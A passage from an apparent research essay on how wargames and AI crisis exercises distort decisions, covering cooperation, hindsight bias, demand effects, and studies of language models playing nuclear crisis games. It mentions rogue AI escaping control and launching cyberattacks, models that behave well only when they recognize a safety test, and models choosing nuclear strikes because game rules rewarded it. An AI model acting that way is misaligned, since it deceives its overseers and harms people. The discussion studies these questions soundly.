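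When people know which round is the last, they usually cooperate for a while before they stop. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyzes five earlier experiments and reports a new one, in which most students played 30 repeated games against changing partners. In the version most favorable to cooperation, each game had eight rounds. During the second half of the session, 88 percent of students in that version cooperated in the first round and 3 percent in the last. Backward induction predicts that nobody will cooperate in either round.

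Most students learned to cooperate as long as their partner did, up to some round near the end, and then to defect. If partners usually start defecting in round seven, a student does better by starting in round six, so cooperation should break down earlier and earlier. It did, but only by about one round for every ten games. In a four-round version with a greater temptation to defect, first-round cooperation soon fell to about 20 percent.

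Embrey and colleagues explain the difference by how much cooperation is worth compared with its risk. In the six-round example, suppose Alphabet thinks there is a probability *q* that Tencent will keep the agreement until someone breaks it, and otherwise expects Tencent to cheat from the start. If Alphabet uses the same conditional strategy, it expects 18*q* + 5(1 − *q*) points. If it always cheats, it expects 10*q* + 6(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is one in nine, so cooperation is worth trying if Alphabet thinks the probability is higher than that. With four rounds, *q* must be at least one in five, and with two rounds, Alphabet would have to be certain that Tencent would cooperate.

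In a six-turn AI game, cooperation should therefore be possible early on and at risk near the end, which matches the late defections that Intelligence Rising facilitators report. But most people play such a game only once, while the students in the new experiment had many chances to learn. In their first eight-round game, only about half of the students followed a consistent plan of cooperating up to a certain round. A first-time player who breaks a treaty halfway through may just be confused or experimenting. Even in the students' early games, though, cooperation fell mostly after the sixth of the eight rounds, so people don't need much practice to notice that the end is near.

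### A real race could also be short

Some of this haste and late betrayal might be realistic. A two-year turn is a problem only if it gives governments too few decisions for each step in the technology. Intelligence Rising has four levels of AI, so a government with twelve actions over six turns gets an average of three per level. If real AI went through similar stages in three years, a government that passed one major AI law a year would average less than one per stage. The game would then give governments too many decisions, although a real government could work on several policies at once. The designers found that their deliberately fast pace of technical progress was closer to reality than they had expected.

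A real race might also have a last move. Cooperation in the repeated game depends on whether the betrayed side can retaliate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that the most advanced AI in their game would probably give its owner a decisive advantage, or at least appear to, and they fear that a state about to lose would attack first. If the winner could disarm its rivals, they could not punish it in a later round. A treaty that held for years might then collapse in the final weeks, much as cooperation does at the end of the game.

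But real leaders would not know when the race will end. Suppose a government thinks the race has a 20 percent chance of ending each year. The chance of another round is then 0.8, well above the example's threshold of 0.5, so the government should keep the agreement. It should break the agreement only if it comes to believe that the race is more likely than not to end this year. Two governments could reach that point at different times or never, whereas all the players in a game learn about the last turn together.

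A real leader who broke the treaty and won would still have to govern a country, keep its allies and perhaps face a court. In a game, the players go home after the facilitator tells them how the world turned out.

The two kinds of ending are hard to tell apart in Intelligence Rising because teams often deploy the most advanced AI in the session's final turn. A betrayal in the third turn, just after a team learns that its rival is about to deploy, would be much better evidence about a real race than the same betrayal ten minutes before the session ends.

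## Hindsight and dramatic framing

Players in a crisis game know before it starts that something will go wrong, because the game exists to simulate a crisis. Officials starting an ordinary workday have no such warning. Most of the alarming reports they read will turn out to be nothing, and they have other work to do.

After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said he didn't think his government had expected Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, because it would have seemed so imprudent. Players in a game about Cuba who heard about unusual Soviet cargo ships would probably think of missiles within minutes. Averch and Lavin, who quote Kennedy's remark, thought that no amount of imagination in designing or playing a game could make up for the lack of surprise.

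### Weak signals and familiar plots

Suppose a data center reports that an AI system has copied some of its own files to an outside server. In this invented example, such a report arrives on 80 percent of the days when an AI really is escaping human control. It also arrives on 5 percent of the days when nothing is wrong, because of software faults and careless engineers. If an AI escapes on one day in a thousand, the chance that a report is genuine is

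(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.016, or under 2 percent.

Someone playing a game about rogue AI might reasonably think, before hearing any report, that there is a 90 percent chance of an escape. For that player, the result is

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.993, or over 99 percent.

The official and the player have both reasoned correctly from the same report, so it may be right for the official to have an engineer look into it tomorrow and for the player to shut down the data center at once.

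A game also has only one emergency. This is fairly realistic once a crisis is under way. Averch and Lavin point out that Kennedy's attention was just as narrow during the Cuban crisis, while other officials dealt with the fighting between China and India. Before anyone has recognized a crisis, though, officials have to notice the signs of it amid everything else the government is doing.

Players know the plots of such stories too. Most people have seen a film in which a machine turns on its makers, and officials know the Cuban crisis as a lesson in firmness. But players don't always act out the stories they know. RAND's Robot Insurgency belongs to a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence, so its players had good reason to blame an AI for the cyberattack immediately. Smith and colleagues report that all four groups instead debated who was responsible and took the possibility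 of a Chinese attack seriously.

### Knowing how it ended

Players of a game based on a real crisis may already know how the crisis ended. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes people's judgment of how likely it was. Participants read a short passage about the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff gave one group no information about how the war had ended. He told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had occurred, so most of the participants in those groups received false information.

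| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the ending | Average estimate by people who thought this outcome had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff found that believing an outcome had occurred made it seem 15 to 23 percentage points more likely. In later experiments, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or to guess the answers of others who didn't know it. Their estimates still leaned toward the outcome they had read. In a 1991 meta-analysis, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham found that the effect was small on average, so Fischhoff's figures are probably at the high end.

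Fischhoff's participants estimated probabilities but made no decisions. In a game, knowing the outcome could also change what players do. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30, 1914, and Germany declared war on it two days later. A player who knows this will probably see mobilization as more dangerous than the Russian ministers did.

### A disguised 1914

Researchers can try to prevent this by hiding which crisis the players are in. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes two such games, run at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961. Students played the leaders of five countries representing European powers. The researchers prepared an international history, statements of each country's policies, personality sketches, and disguised versions of the diplomatic messages of 1914. The messages contained no explicit geography. None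 of the five countries represented Serbia, although the real crisis began with Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia.

Hermann and Hermann couldn't establish how well the disguise worked. They gave players a list of historical events and asked how closely the game resembled each one. Most players marked several events, so it was unclear whether the game reminded them of 1914 much more than of, say, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. The list may have prompted some players to choose the First World War. Hermann and Hermann also didn't ask players when they had noticed a resemblance, and a messenger seems to have suggested the parallel to several of them near the end of one game. Six of the nine messengers, who had a better overall view than the players, reported a similarity to 1914.

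Hermann and Hermann compared the students with the real leaders by rating the hostility of the players' messages and using similar data from 1914. One statistical result in the historical data was significant for the five powers but not when Serbia was included, so the comparison depended partly on the choice of countries. They presented the two games as a trial of a method, and two games are far too few to show whether students choose as the leaders of 1914 did.

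Even with a hundred games, not knowing whether players recognized the scenario would be a problem. Players who recognize 1914 might copy what the real leaders did, which would make the game look accurate, or they might call a peace conference because they know the real crisis led to war. A thorough disguise creates another problem because it changes the geography, and leaders in 1914 cared a great deal about which countries bordered theirs.

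Less famous conflicts are easier to disguise. *Role Playing*, by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (2001), summarizes experiments on five real conflicts and decisions. Armstrong disguised the participants in these events so that players wouldn't recognize them, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool*. The role-players' decisions matched the real ones in 56 percent of 143 predictions, while experts who gave their opinion without role-playing were right in 16 percent of 172.

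This is some of the best evidence that role-play can reproduce real decisions, but hindsight may have affected the choice of cases. Armstrong warns that researchers who pick past events may prefer those whose outcomes would surprise an expert. Experts would predict these cases less accurately than ordinary ones, which would exaggerate the advantage of role-play.

### Explaining the result afterwards

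Even players who start without knowing the ending know it by the time they discuss the game. By then their moves have been recorded, so hindsight can distort only how they explain and judge those moves.

At the end of RAND's exercise, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first responses. By then they know that uncontrolled AI agents launched the cyberattack. Players who had wanted to confront China may feel that they missed something obvious, because the response they favored would have made it very hard to cooperate with Beijing against the AI. But the first briefing didn't identify the attacker. If the script had blamed China, the same players might have found that equally obvious. RAND's notetakers record the discussion as it happens, so the evidence that players were uncertain doesn't depend on their memory.

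Some RAND groups also work backward from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it. Hindsight can help here. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations, with more specific incidents, for an event they took as certain than for one that might not happen. Longer explanations aren't necessarily more accurate, but they give planners more to check. In two of the four runs, participants working backward discussed putting shutdown switches in many networked products, but they also raised problems with security and civil rights and didn't treat the switches as an obvious solution that somebody had overlooked.

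Hindsight also affects which games people remember. Armstrong retells the story of a role-play in which senior American officers found that limited bombing of North Vietnam would fail, as it later did. People would have much less reason to repeat the story if the game had wrongly predicted success. The mock conventions at Washington and Lee University, where students try to predict a party's presidential nominee, provide a fairer test because Armstrong counts the misses too. The students picked the right candidate at 13 of 18 conventions through 1984. For the 12 conventions that could be compared with opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times.

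### Detailed stories seem more likely

A good briefing gives players a chain of events that makes sense. This helps them imagine the situation, but it can also make the situation seem more likely than it is.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The second figure should not be higher, because every case in which both events happen includes a suspension.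 The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

The same mistake is easy to make with an AI scenario, because each added step makes the briefing more convincing but the whole story less likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a vast cyberattack in some period, a 20 percent chance that AI agents acting alone are behind any such attack, and a 30 percent chance that such agents would then spread around the world. The chance of all three happening is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6 percent.

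Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. But in a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, the effect depended on how easy the event was to imagine. Students who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to get it, while those who tried to imagine one with vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

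A sudden attack by robots is easy to imagine, like the headache, while a company gradually handing its decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back is harder to imagine, like the inflamed liver. If these results apply to games, players may go home more worried about the first danger and less worried about the second, regardless of the actual odds. This extrapolates from short exercises to an afternoon of role-play. Greater worry is also not necessarily a mistake, since a player who had never considered the danger may have underestimated it.

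### Keeping the story going

Facilitators have a practical reason to prevent a crisis from ending early. Each of the 1964 RAND games took three or four people two to four weeks to prepare and run. The facilitators of one game changed a smaller country's behavior to keep the crisis going just after the Soviet team told them it was willing to accept the American terms.

Averch and Lavin considered the change legitimate given their limited resources, but acknowledged that it made the game less realistic. The change also weakens the finding that all three crises escalated, because at least one might have ended sooner in a Soviet concession. They also note that most political crises have not led to war.

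In RAND's recent exercises, the second turn usually makes the crisis worse, though sometimes the crisis only moves in an unexpected direction. Because the script is written in advance, a worse second turn isn't evidence that the players chose badly in the first. But expecting the crisis to worsen can affect their choices. Participants in Robot Insurgency said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favor more aggressive and preventive measures. People who have played such a game before, or who know the usual plot of disaster films, have an extra reason to expect another attack, while a real National Security Council would have to consider that the worst might be over.

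Players can create drama themselves, especially when they have little else to do. At the preview of The Endgame, teams could announce almost anything, subject to the game master's judgment. The United States and China went to war early. The three people representing the entire public had little to do until they attempted a coup.

Three people at a table can agree on a coup in a minute, but a real one would need soldiers or a large organized movement, and most of the public would be at work. The players may have had in mind that people with no peaceful way to influence their government sometimes revolt, but the coup would be better evidence of public anger if they had first tried and failed to get their way through elections, strikes or lawsuits. The game designer who attended the preview blamed the way the game represented the public. He suggested adding many more people to the role and letting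 them vote, start companies or lead labor and anti-AI movements. In an earlier version, the players representing the European Union had also found little to do, and the final game left that team out.

### Putting rare decisions in front of players

The best defense of dramatic framing is that a realistic game would hardly ever reach the decision it was meant to study. If an AI escaped on one day in a thousand, players would have to play through nearly three years of days, on average, to face one escape. Flight instructors simulate engine failures because real ones are rare, and game designers skip the uneventful days for the same reason.

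Drama can also make decisions more realistic. Peter Perla and Ed McGrady argue that wargames get their power from storytelling. In their view, as described in World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, victory and defeat in a good game affect players psychologically, which gives them a stake in the result. This fits FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment, in which people's hypothetical choices came closer to real ones as the situation became more vivid.

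Real officials, like players, know they are in a crisis once they have recognized it, so a game can still provide evidence about what officials would do next. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to know who had launched the attack, looked for ways to shut down particular systems rather than everything, and thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI. Those needs would be much the same whether such an attack was likely or very unlikely. Dougherty, in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, writes that pandemic games held before COVID-19 often "eerily predicted" what happened, including the policy hurdles the government faced. Hindsight makes the successful predictions easier to notice, but a game can reveal obstacles to a response without predicting when a pandemic will start.

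Players can't learn from the game how likely such a crisis is or how quickly a government would recognize it, because the designers decided both. In Robot Insurgency, nobody could miss the attack, and the players learn its cause after only a week. Real investigators might take months or blame the wrong country. A plan to isolate infected data centers could work well in the second turn but fail in reality, because the AI might have spread too far before anyone knew it was responsible.

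## Guessing what the designer wants

Players can learn things from a scenario that no real official could know, because designers decide what it contains. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer playing NAVTAG, a naval warfare computer game once used for training. Turns normally lasted two minutes but shortened to 30 seconds when missiles were on the way. The officer left his radars off until the turns got shorter, then turned them on and fired at the missiles.

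The officer was reading the software in order to win. Players also look for signs of what a game's designers have in mind, sometimes for other reasons. Psychologists call these signs demand characteristics. Participants use them to infer what an exercise is for and how the organizers expect them to behave.

### An anomaly in the briefing

Suppose the Alphabet team reads in a briefing that one of its unreleased models used 3 percent more computing power last night than its work required, and that the engineers don't know why. A real company gets many such reports, and nearly all of them come from a faulty meter or a job that somebody forgot to stop. But this is the only fault in a two-page briefing, and it is so specific that a player assumes the designer included it for a reason. Because the game is about the dangers of AI, the player guesses that the model is probably doing something it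 shouldn't, and that the lesson is probably that companies ignore early warnings.

Some invented numbers show how this reasoning can be sound. Suppose the player starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the designer has planned a story about a rogue model. A designer with such a story might plant a clue like this 60 percent of the time, while a designer without one might include it as background 5 percent of the time. The odds of a rogue model are then 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. An engineer who knows that one such report in a thousand has a sinister cause should put the chance at 0.1 percent. Unlike a player who expects disaster from the start, this one had no strong expectation before reading the sentence and became confident mostly because the designer chose to include it.

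The player's next move depends on what they want from the game. One player delays the model's release because that seems to be the intended lesson. Another releases it on schedule, suspecting that the clue is meant to trick nervous players and hoping to outwit the designer. A third calls for an outside audit, mainly to impress the facilitator, who works on AI safety. None of these choices is good evidence of what the head of Alphabet would do about an odd figure in a computing report.

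Real briefings are selective too. Several people have to decide that an anomaly deserves the president's time before it reaches the president, who is right to take that as a sign of its importance. The distortion is therefore smaller for someone playing a president than for someone playing the engineer who reads the raw logs. But a game's designer may include a report only because the next turn depends on it, while a real president can ask an aide why a report is there and get a reason that has to do with the actual situation.

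### Orne's good subjects

The psychiatrist Martin Orne made the idea of demand characteristics famous. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), he described telling people to do five push-ups. Acquaintances he had asked for a favor typically responded "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in a short experiment typically responded "Where?"

Orne was looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. He gave participants 2,000 sheets of addition problems and told them to keep working until he came back. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participant did. Orne then had people tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next one. They still worked for hours, and said afterwards that they had taken it for something like an endurance test.

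People in an experiment assume that their task has a purpose, even when it has none. Orne thought that they try to work out the purpose, and then try to be good subjects by acting in ways that would confirm the hypothesis. Their clues include rumors about the research, the wording of the invitation, the experimenter's manner and the room itself. A crisis game offers all of these clues, plus a briefing full of deliberately chosen details.

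Orne showed that people will do a great deal for an experimenter. Researchers have since tried to measure how much a hint about the hypothesis changes an ordinary choice, which his finding doesn't establish.

### Telling people what to do

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, pushed people in both directions on purpose. About 19,000 people took part online in standard economic tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. The researchers told some of them that they expected participants to invest or give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If these open hints are stronger than any hints already present in the task, then the choice people would make with no wish to please lies somewhere between the two averages.

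Across eleven tasks, the two averages were only 0.13 standard deviations apart. Stronger wording, which told people they would "do us a favor" by choosing more or less, widened the gap to about 0.6. For a yes-or-no decision on which players split about evenly, these gaps correspond to roughly 6 and 30 percentage points. In another experiment, people made the same choice twice, the second time with the stronger wording. About 65 percent moved in the requested direction, 30 percent didn't change, and 5 percent moved in the opposite direction.

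De Quidt and colleagues found that people making hypothetical choices complied with the researcher's wishes about as much as people playing for money, although the sums were small. One might expect more compliance when choices are hypothetical, because people then give up no money to please the researcher.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political experiments with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether the United States should use force against it. Some read that the country was a democracy, which usually makes people less willing to attack. Telling respondents beforehand what result the researchers expected made no detectable difference in this experiment or the other four.

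Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's online labor market, the bonus increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 percentage points. In a more representative sample, it had no detectable effect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* also reports that open hints had no effect, based on 2,254 people.

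These results might simply show that people skim surveys. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) raises this objection. Some of Mummolo and Peterson's own data support it, since many of their respondents couldn't pick the hypothesis from a short list a few minutes after reading it. In de Quidt and colleagues' representative sample, people who passed an attention test responded more to the hints than those who failed.

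Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, asked whether a dishonest researcher could use such hints to hide a real pattern. People tend to overpay for a small chance of a prize and underpay for a large one. The researchers asked some students to name lower prices than they normally would and others to name higher ones. Students asked to go low still offered an average of $1.74 for a one-in-ten chance of winning $10, which is worth $1 on average. Those asked to go high offered only about $6.11 for a nine-in-ten chance, worth $9. The pattern still appeared, though in larger online samples the same requests could produce a difference where none should exist.

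*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews work of this kind and concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

That conclusion is more reassuring for experiments than for most crisis games. An experiment usually compares two conditions, and if a wish to please shifts both by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct. Organizers of crisis games more often report what teams did than compare two versions. Suppose players in two versions of a game release untested systems 15 percentage points less often than they would in reality, because they want to look responsible. The difference between the versions would be unaffected, but a report that 40 percent of teams released their systems would be 15 points too low.

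### A day in a room with the designers

The participants in these experiments were at their computers, often alone and anonymous. Even Winichakul and colleagues' "laboratory" students took part online, with recorded instructions. Mummolo and Peterson point out that demand effects in laboratory studies come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give in person, which an online survey can't transmit. In a four-hour game, a facilitator who leans forward when somebody mentions safety testing gives the players such a cue, perhaps unknowingly.

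A player who guesses what the facilitator thinks is plausible may also get more dice or a more favorable description of the results, whereas a survey respondent gains nothing by guessing the hypothesis. Over several turns, a team can learn which kinds of proposal go well. These rewards resemble Mummolo and Peterson's bonus, which sometimes changed people's answers, unlike their plain statement of the hypothesis.

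Strong cues would also undermine de Quidt and colleagues' method, because it relies on the open hint being stronger than the hints already there. Suppose the invitation and the hosts have left a player 90 percent sure that the organizers want caution. The researchers then say they expect boldness, which alone would make a neutral person 75 percent sure that they want boldness. The odds in favor of caution fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the player is still 75 percent sure that the organizers want caution. Players would lean toward caution under either hint, and their natural choice would lie outside the range meant to contain it.

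Being in the same room doesn't always matter, however. De Quidt and colleagues cite an experiment in Sierra Leone in which the presence of a white foreigner changed how much people gave away, and another in which an actor delivered the instructions in a way meant to influence participants but failed. Crisis games may also weaken the effect, because teammates can challenge a choice that only makes sense as a way to please the host, and players absorbed in a negotiation may stop thinking about the designer.

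Some deference to the facilitator is realistic. In RAND's exercises, the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. If participants drift toward the view the facilitator seems to hold, real officials might well do the same with a real advisor. De Quidt and colleagues make a similar point about experiments on pay: part of a worker's response to a bonus may come from wanting to do what the employer wants. The deference is an artifact of the game only if players yield to the facilitator more than they would to a real advisor, or if the facilitator wants something a real advisor wouldn't.

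### Fighting the scenario

Some players see the intended lesson and resist it. Someone from an AI company may suspect that a game is meant to show companies being reckless, and object in the first ten minutes that no company would give a model so much access to its systems. The objection gives the player a reason to dismiss any disaster Alphabet then causes, and it will be forgotten if Alphabet does well. Rubel calls this fighting the scenario, and he has seen it in very different kinds of games.

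This protection takes little effort, so the people most likely to use it are probably those with the most to lose by playing badly in front of colleagues. These are often the experts whom organizers most wanted to invite. A player who has declared the premise false also has little reason to think hard about how to respond to it, and may spend the afternoon bargaining with the facilitator instead of with the other teams.

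Senior players can even change the game itself. Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, recalls watching a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play. This seriously damaged the results for the game's sponsor, a serving four-star officer, because the director didn't stand up to the retired officer.

But players who object are sometimes right. In an essay printed with Weuve and colleagues' catalog, Rubel describes a college game in which the commanders of friendly aircraft kept complaining about their results. The staff eventually found that the computer simulation made these aircraft only 25 percent effective at night. Its programmers had apparently written that rule before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles arrived.

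A facilitator can check whether a player also objects to mistakes that help their own side. A commander who complains about weak aircraft at night but not about missiles that never miss is probably protecting himself. It is harder to check whether an objection is correct in AI games. The staff could look up what night-vision goggles do, but nobody can quickly settle how much access a company will give its models in three years.

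### When the facilitator says no

Players get their clearest evidence of what a designer wants when the facilitator forbids something reasonable. Suppose the Chinese team offers in the second turn to halt its most advanced project and admit inspectors if the Americans do the same. The facilitator, who has planned three more turns around a race, replies that Beijing would never agree to that. The players may conclude that the game is supposed to end in a race. They can then play along or, as Rubel puts it, "mentally disengage."

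Weuve and colleagues report that players who feel they have no control generally behave like bored players. They stir up trouble, step out of their roles or refuse to play, and they tend to get others to do the same. Players can feel this way even if nothing is explicitly forbidden, for example if they lose without knowing why or never learn whether an action had any effect.

The record will show that China raced, whether the Chinese players are obliging the facilitator or have given up. It should also include China's earlier offer to stop and the fact that it was blocked, because otherwise an analyst could easily take the race as evidence about Chinese strategy. The players' effort may hint at which reaction it was, since a team that has given up will probably hold shorter discussions and stop bargaining with the others.

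Real governments also overrule their negotiators, so a refusal isn't necessarily artificial. If the facilitator can give a reason that the Chinese government could plausibly have, such as fear that inspectors would steal military secrets, the team can offer a different kind of inspection. No offer will succeed, though, if the real reason is the game's schedule.

### Games run by people who worry about AI

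Players often know what the organizers of an AI game think. Intelligence Rising grew out of two institutes known for studying threats to humanity's survival, and the AI Futures Project published a forecast of superhuman AI before many people played its game. Even if the organizers stay neutral during the session, the players may have read their work.

This could affect play in opposite ways. Players may act cautiously because they expect the hosts to approve, much as an AI model that recognizes a safety test may behave well only for the test. Or they may decide that the exercise is meant as a warning and support that message by racing, which also makes a better story. Players who race for this reason are still good subjects in Orne's sense, even though their characters behave badly.

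Players also want to please people other than the hosts. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don’t know that they don’t know*, argues that military players try to win the approval of their boss or community, for instance by showing that their own service's favorite weapon is the best. By the same logic, someone from an AI company might play Alphabet as a model of responsibility to please colleagues, whatever the hosts believe.

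Organizers could test the two explanations by running the same scenario many times and changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the game | If players perform caution for approval | If players act out a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts known to worry about AI replace hosts with no known opinion | Fewer early releases | More early releases |
| Players vote by secret ballot instead of openly | More early releases | Little change |
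| The invitation promises to show how AI races go wrong, instead of offering practice in crisis decisions | Little change, or fewer early releases | More early releases |

The secret ballot helps distinguish players who want approval from players who vote for disaster so that the game serves as a warning, because only the first group needs others to see how they voted. If none of the changes makes a difference, players are probably paying little attention to what the organizers want. The effects could also cancel out if half the players become more cautious and half more reckless. To check for this, organizers could ask each player afterwards what they thought the organizers hoped to see, then compare the choices of players who gave different answers.

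The number of sessions needed is a serious obstacle. By the usual formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations requires about 15.7/*d*² sessions in each group. A difference of 0.6 requires 44 sessions per group, slightly more than the 43 that the designers of Intelligence Rising reviewed in total. A difference of 0.13 requires about 930 per group.

The test would need fewer players if each one repeated a decision at the end, after hearing that the organizers expect more early releases, or fewer. De Quidt and colleagues got similar results from this method and from comparing separate groups. But Orne remarked that even the dullest college student who takes a test before and after some treatment knows that the researchers expect a change.

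## Language models as players

Few organizers could recruit enough people for 930 sessions in each group, but language models make it feasible to run that many games. The model receives the briefing and writes its decision as text. It doesn't tire and has no boss to impress, so some artifacts of human play should disappear. Others should remain because the model also has nothing real to lose and plays under the same rules. Models also introduce new artifacts because they have learned from an enormous amount of writing, including war novels and strategy textbooks, and can sometimes detect that a prompt is a test.

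The real-world counterpart of a model's choice in a game is the advice the same model would give if a government were actually relying on it. How that advice would compare with an official's choice is a separate question, as it is for a student playing the president.

### A nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises, six for each pair of rivals and one for each model against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led invented superpowers inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. It then secretly chose its real action from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

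At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Counting the two sides separately, the models used them in about 76 percent of their 42 appearances. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulates accidents turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly.

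The rules encouraged this, because whoever chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Conceding therefore gave the opponent territory. Nuclear strikes reduced both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect the score. Another rule made threats to destroy cities much weaker until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a side that wanted its threats to count had a reason to use a small nuclear weapon. Payne did not show the models the numbers behind the options, but they saw how each turn changed the balance.

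The briefings also encouraged escalation. One scenario included a warning that the enemy was about to launch and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game using this scenario, Gemini started an all-out war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude doubted the intelligence reports and began by returning its forces to their original positions. In a different scenario, Claude justified threatening a strategic nuclear strike partly by citing the "instruction" that its opportunity might not come again. This was background information, but Claude treated it as a direction from the designer, as human players sometimes do.

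The leaders' profiles may have had a similar effect. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman," partly because it described its own unpredictability as a tool, but the profile of one of the two leaders already called him unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Payne's reply to this kind of objection is that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but because every game included rules and briefings, it doesn't show how much these made all three models escalate.

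GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. In games without a stated deadline, which could last 40 turns, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances. It used them in all eight of its games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. In one game, the side with more territory at the end would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and launched a tactical nuclear strike.

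This looks like a last-turn effect, but the games with deadlines also had more desperate stories, including the imminent first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. He says that in earlier runs of the first-strike scenario, nobody enforced the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those runs.

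### The same model without a score

Two other studies tested GPT-5.2 on nuclear decisions, with very different results. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a board game. The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expect it to win, and its opponent can't retaliate. In one version, the country already controls 55 percent of a resource to its opponent's 10 percent and will win without launching. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs of that version. In one run in Japanese, it reasoned in part that the game modeled no negative consequences.

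Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 crises. The models chose among five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons, and had no score or opponent. All eight recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of their answers.

| | Goal | What nuclear use achieved under the rules | How often GPT-5.2 used or recommended it |
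|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, games with deadlines | Gain territory from a rival | Usually gained territory | In all 8 appearances |
| Payne, games without deadlines | Gain territory from a rival | Usually gained territory | In 1 of 6 appearances |
| Touchent | Win a board game | Won immediately | In 93–100% of runs, depending on the version and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a country | Nothing, as there was no score | In under 0.01% of answers |

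The many chances GPT-5.2 had to use a nuclear weapon in a tournament game can't explain the gap between the studies. At 0.01 percent per decision, it would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of using one at least once in 20 turns. The benchmark also included severe crises, such as one in which the enemy has destroyed half of the country's nuclear arsenal. Still, the studies differ in too many other ways to determine how much of the gap comes from the score.

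Touchent also came close to observing an effect of the game itself. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine made the decision when it was a move in an academic game. However, refusing to answer isn't the same as advising restraint, and Jensen and colleagues had almost no refusals with their multiple-choice questions, which didn't mention a game.

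Other changes to the prompt also had large effects. When neither side was ahead in the board game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs. In the benchmark, models threatened or recommended nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, but the models may also be portraying North Korea as their training data does.

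### A cautious Russia

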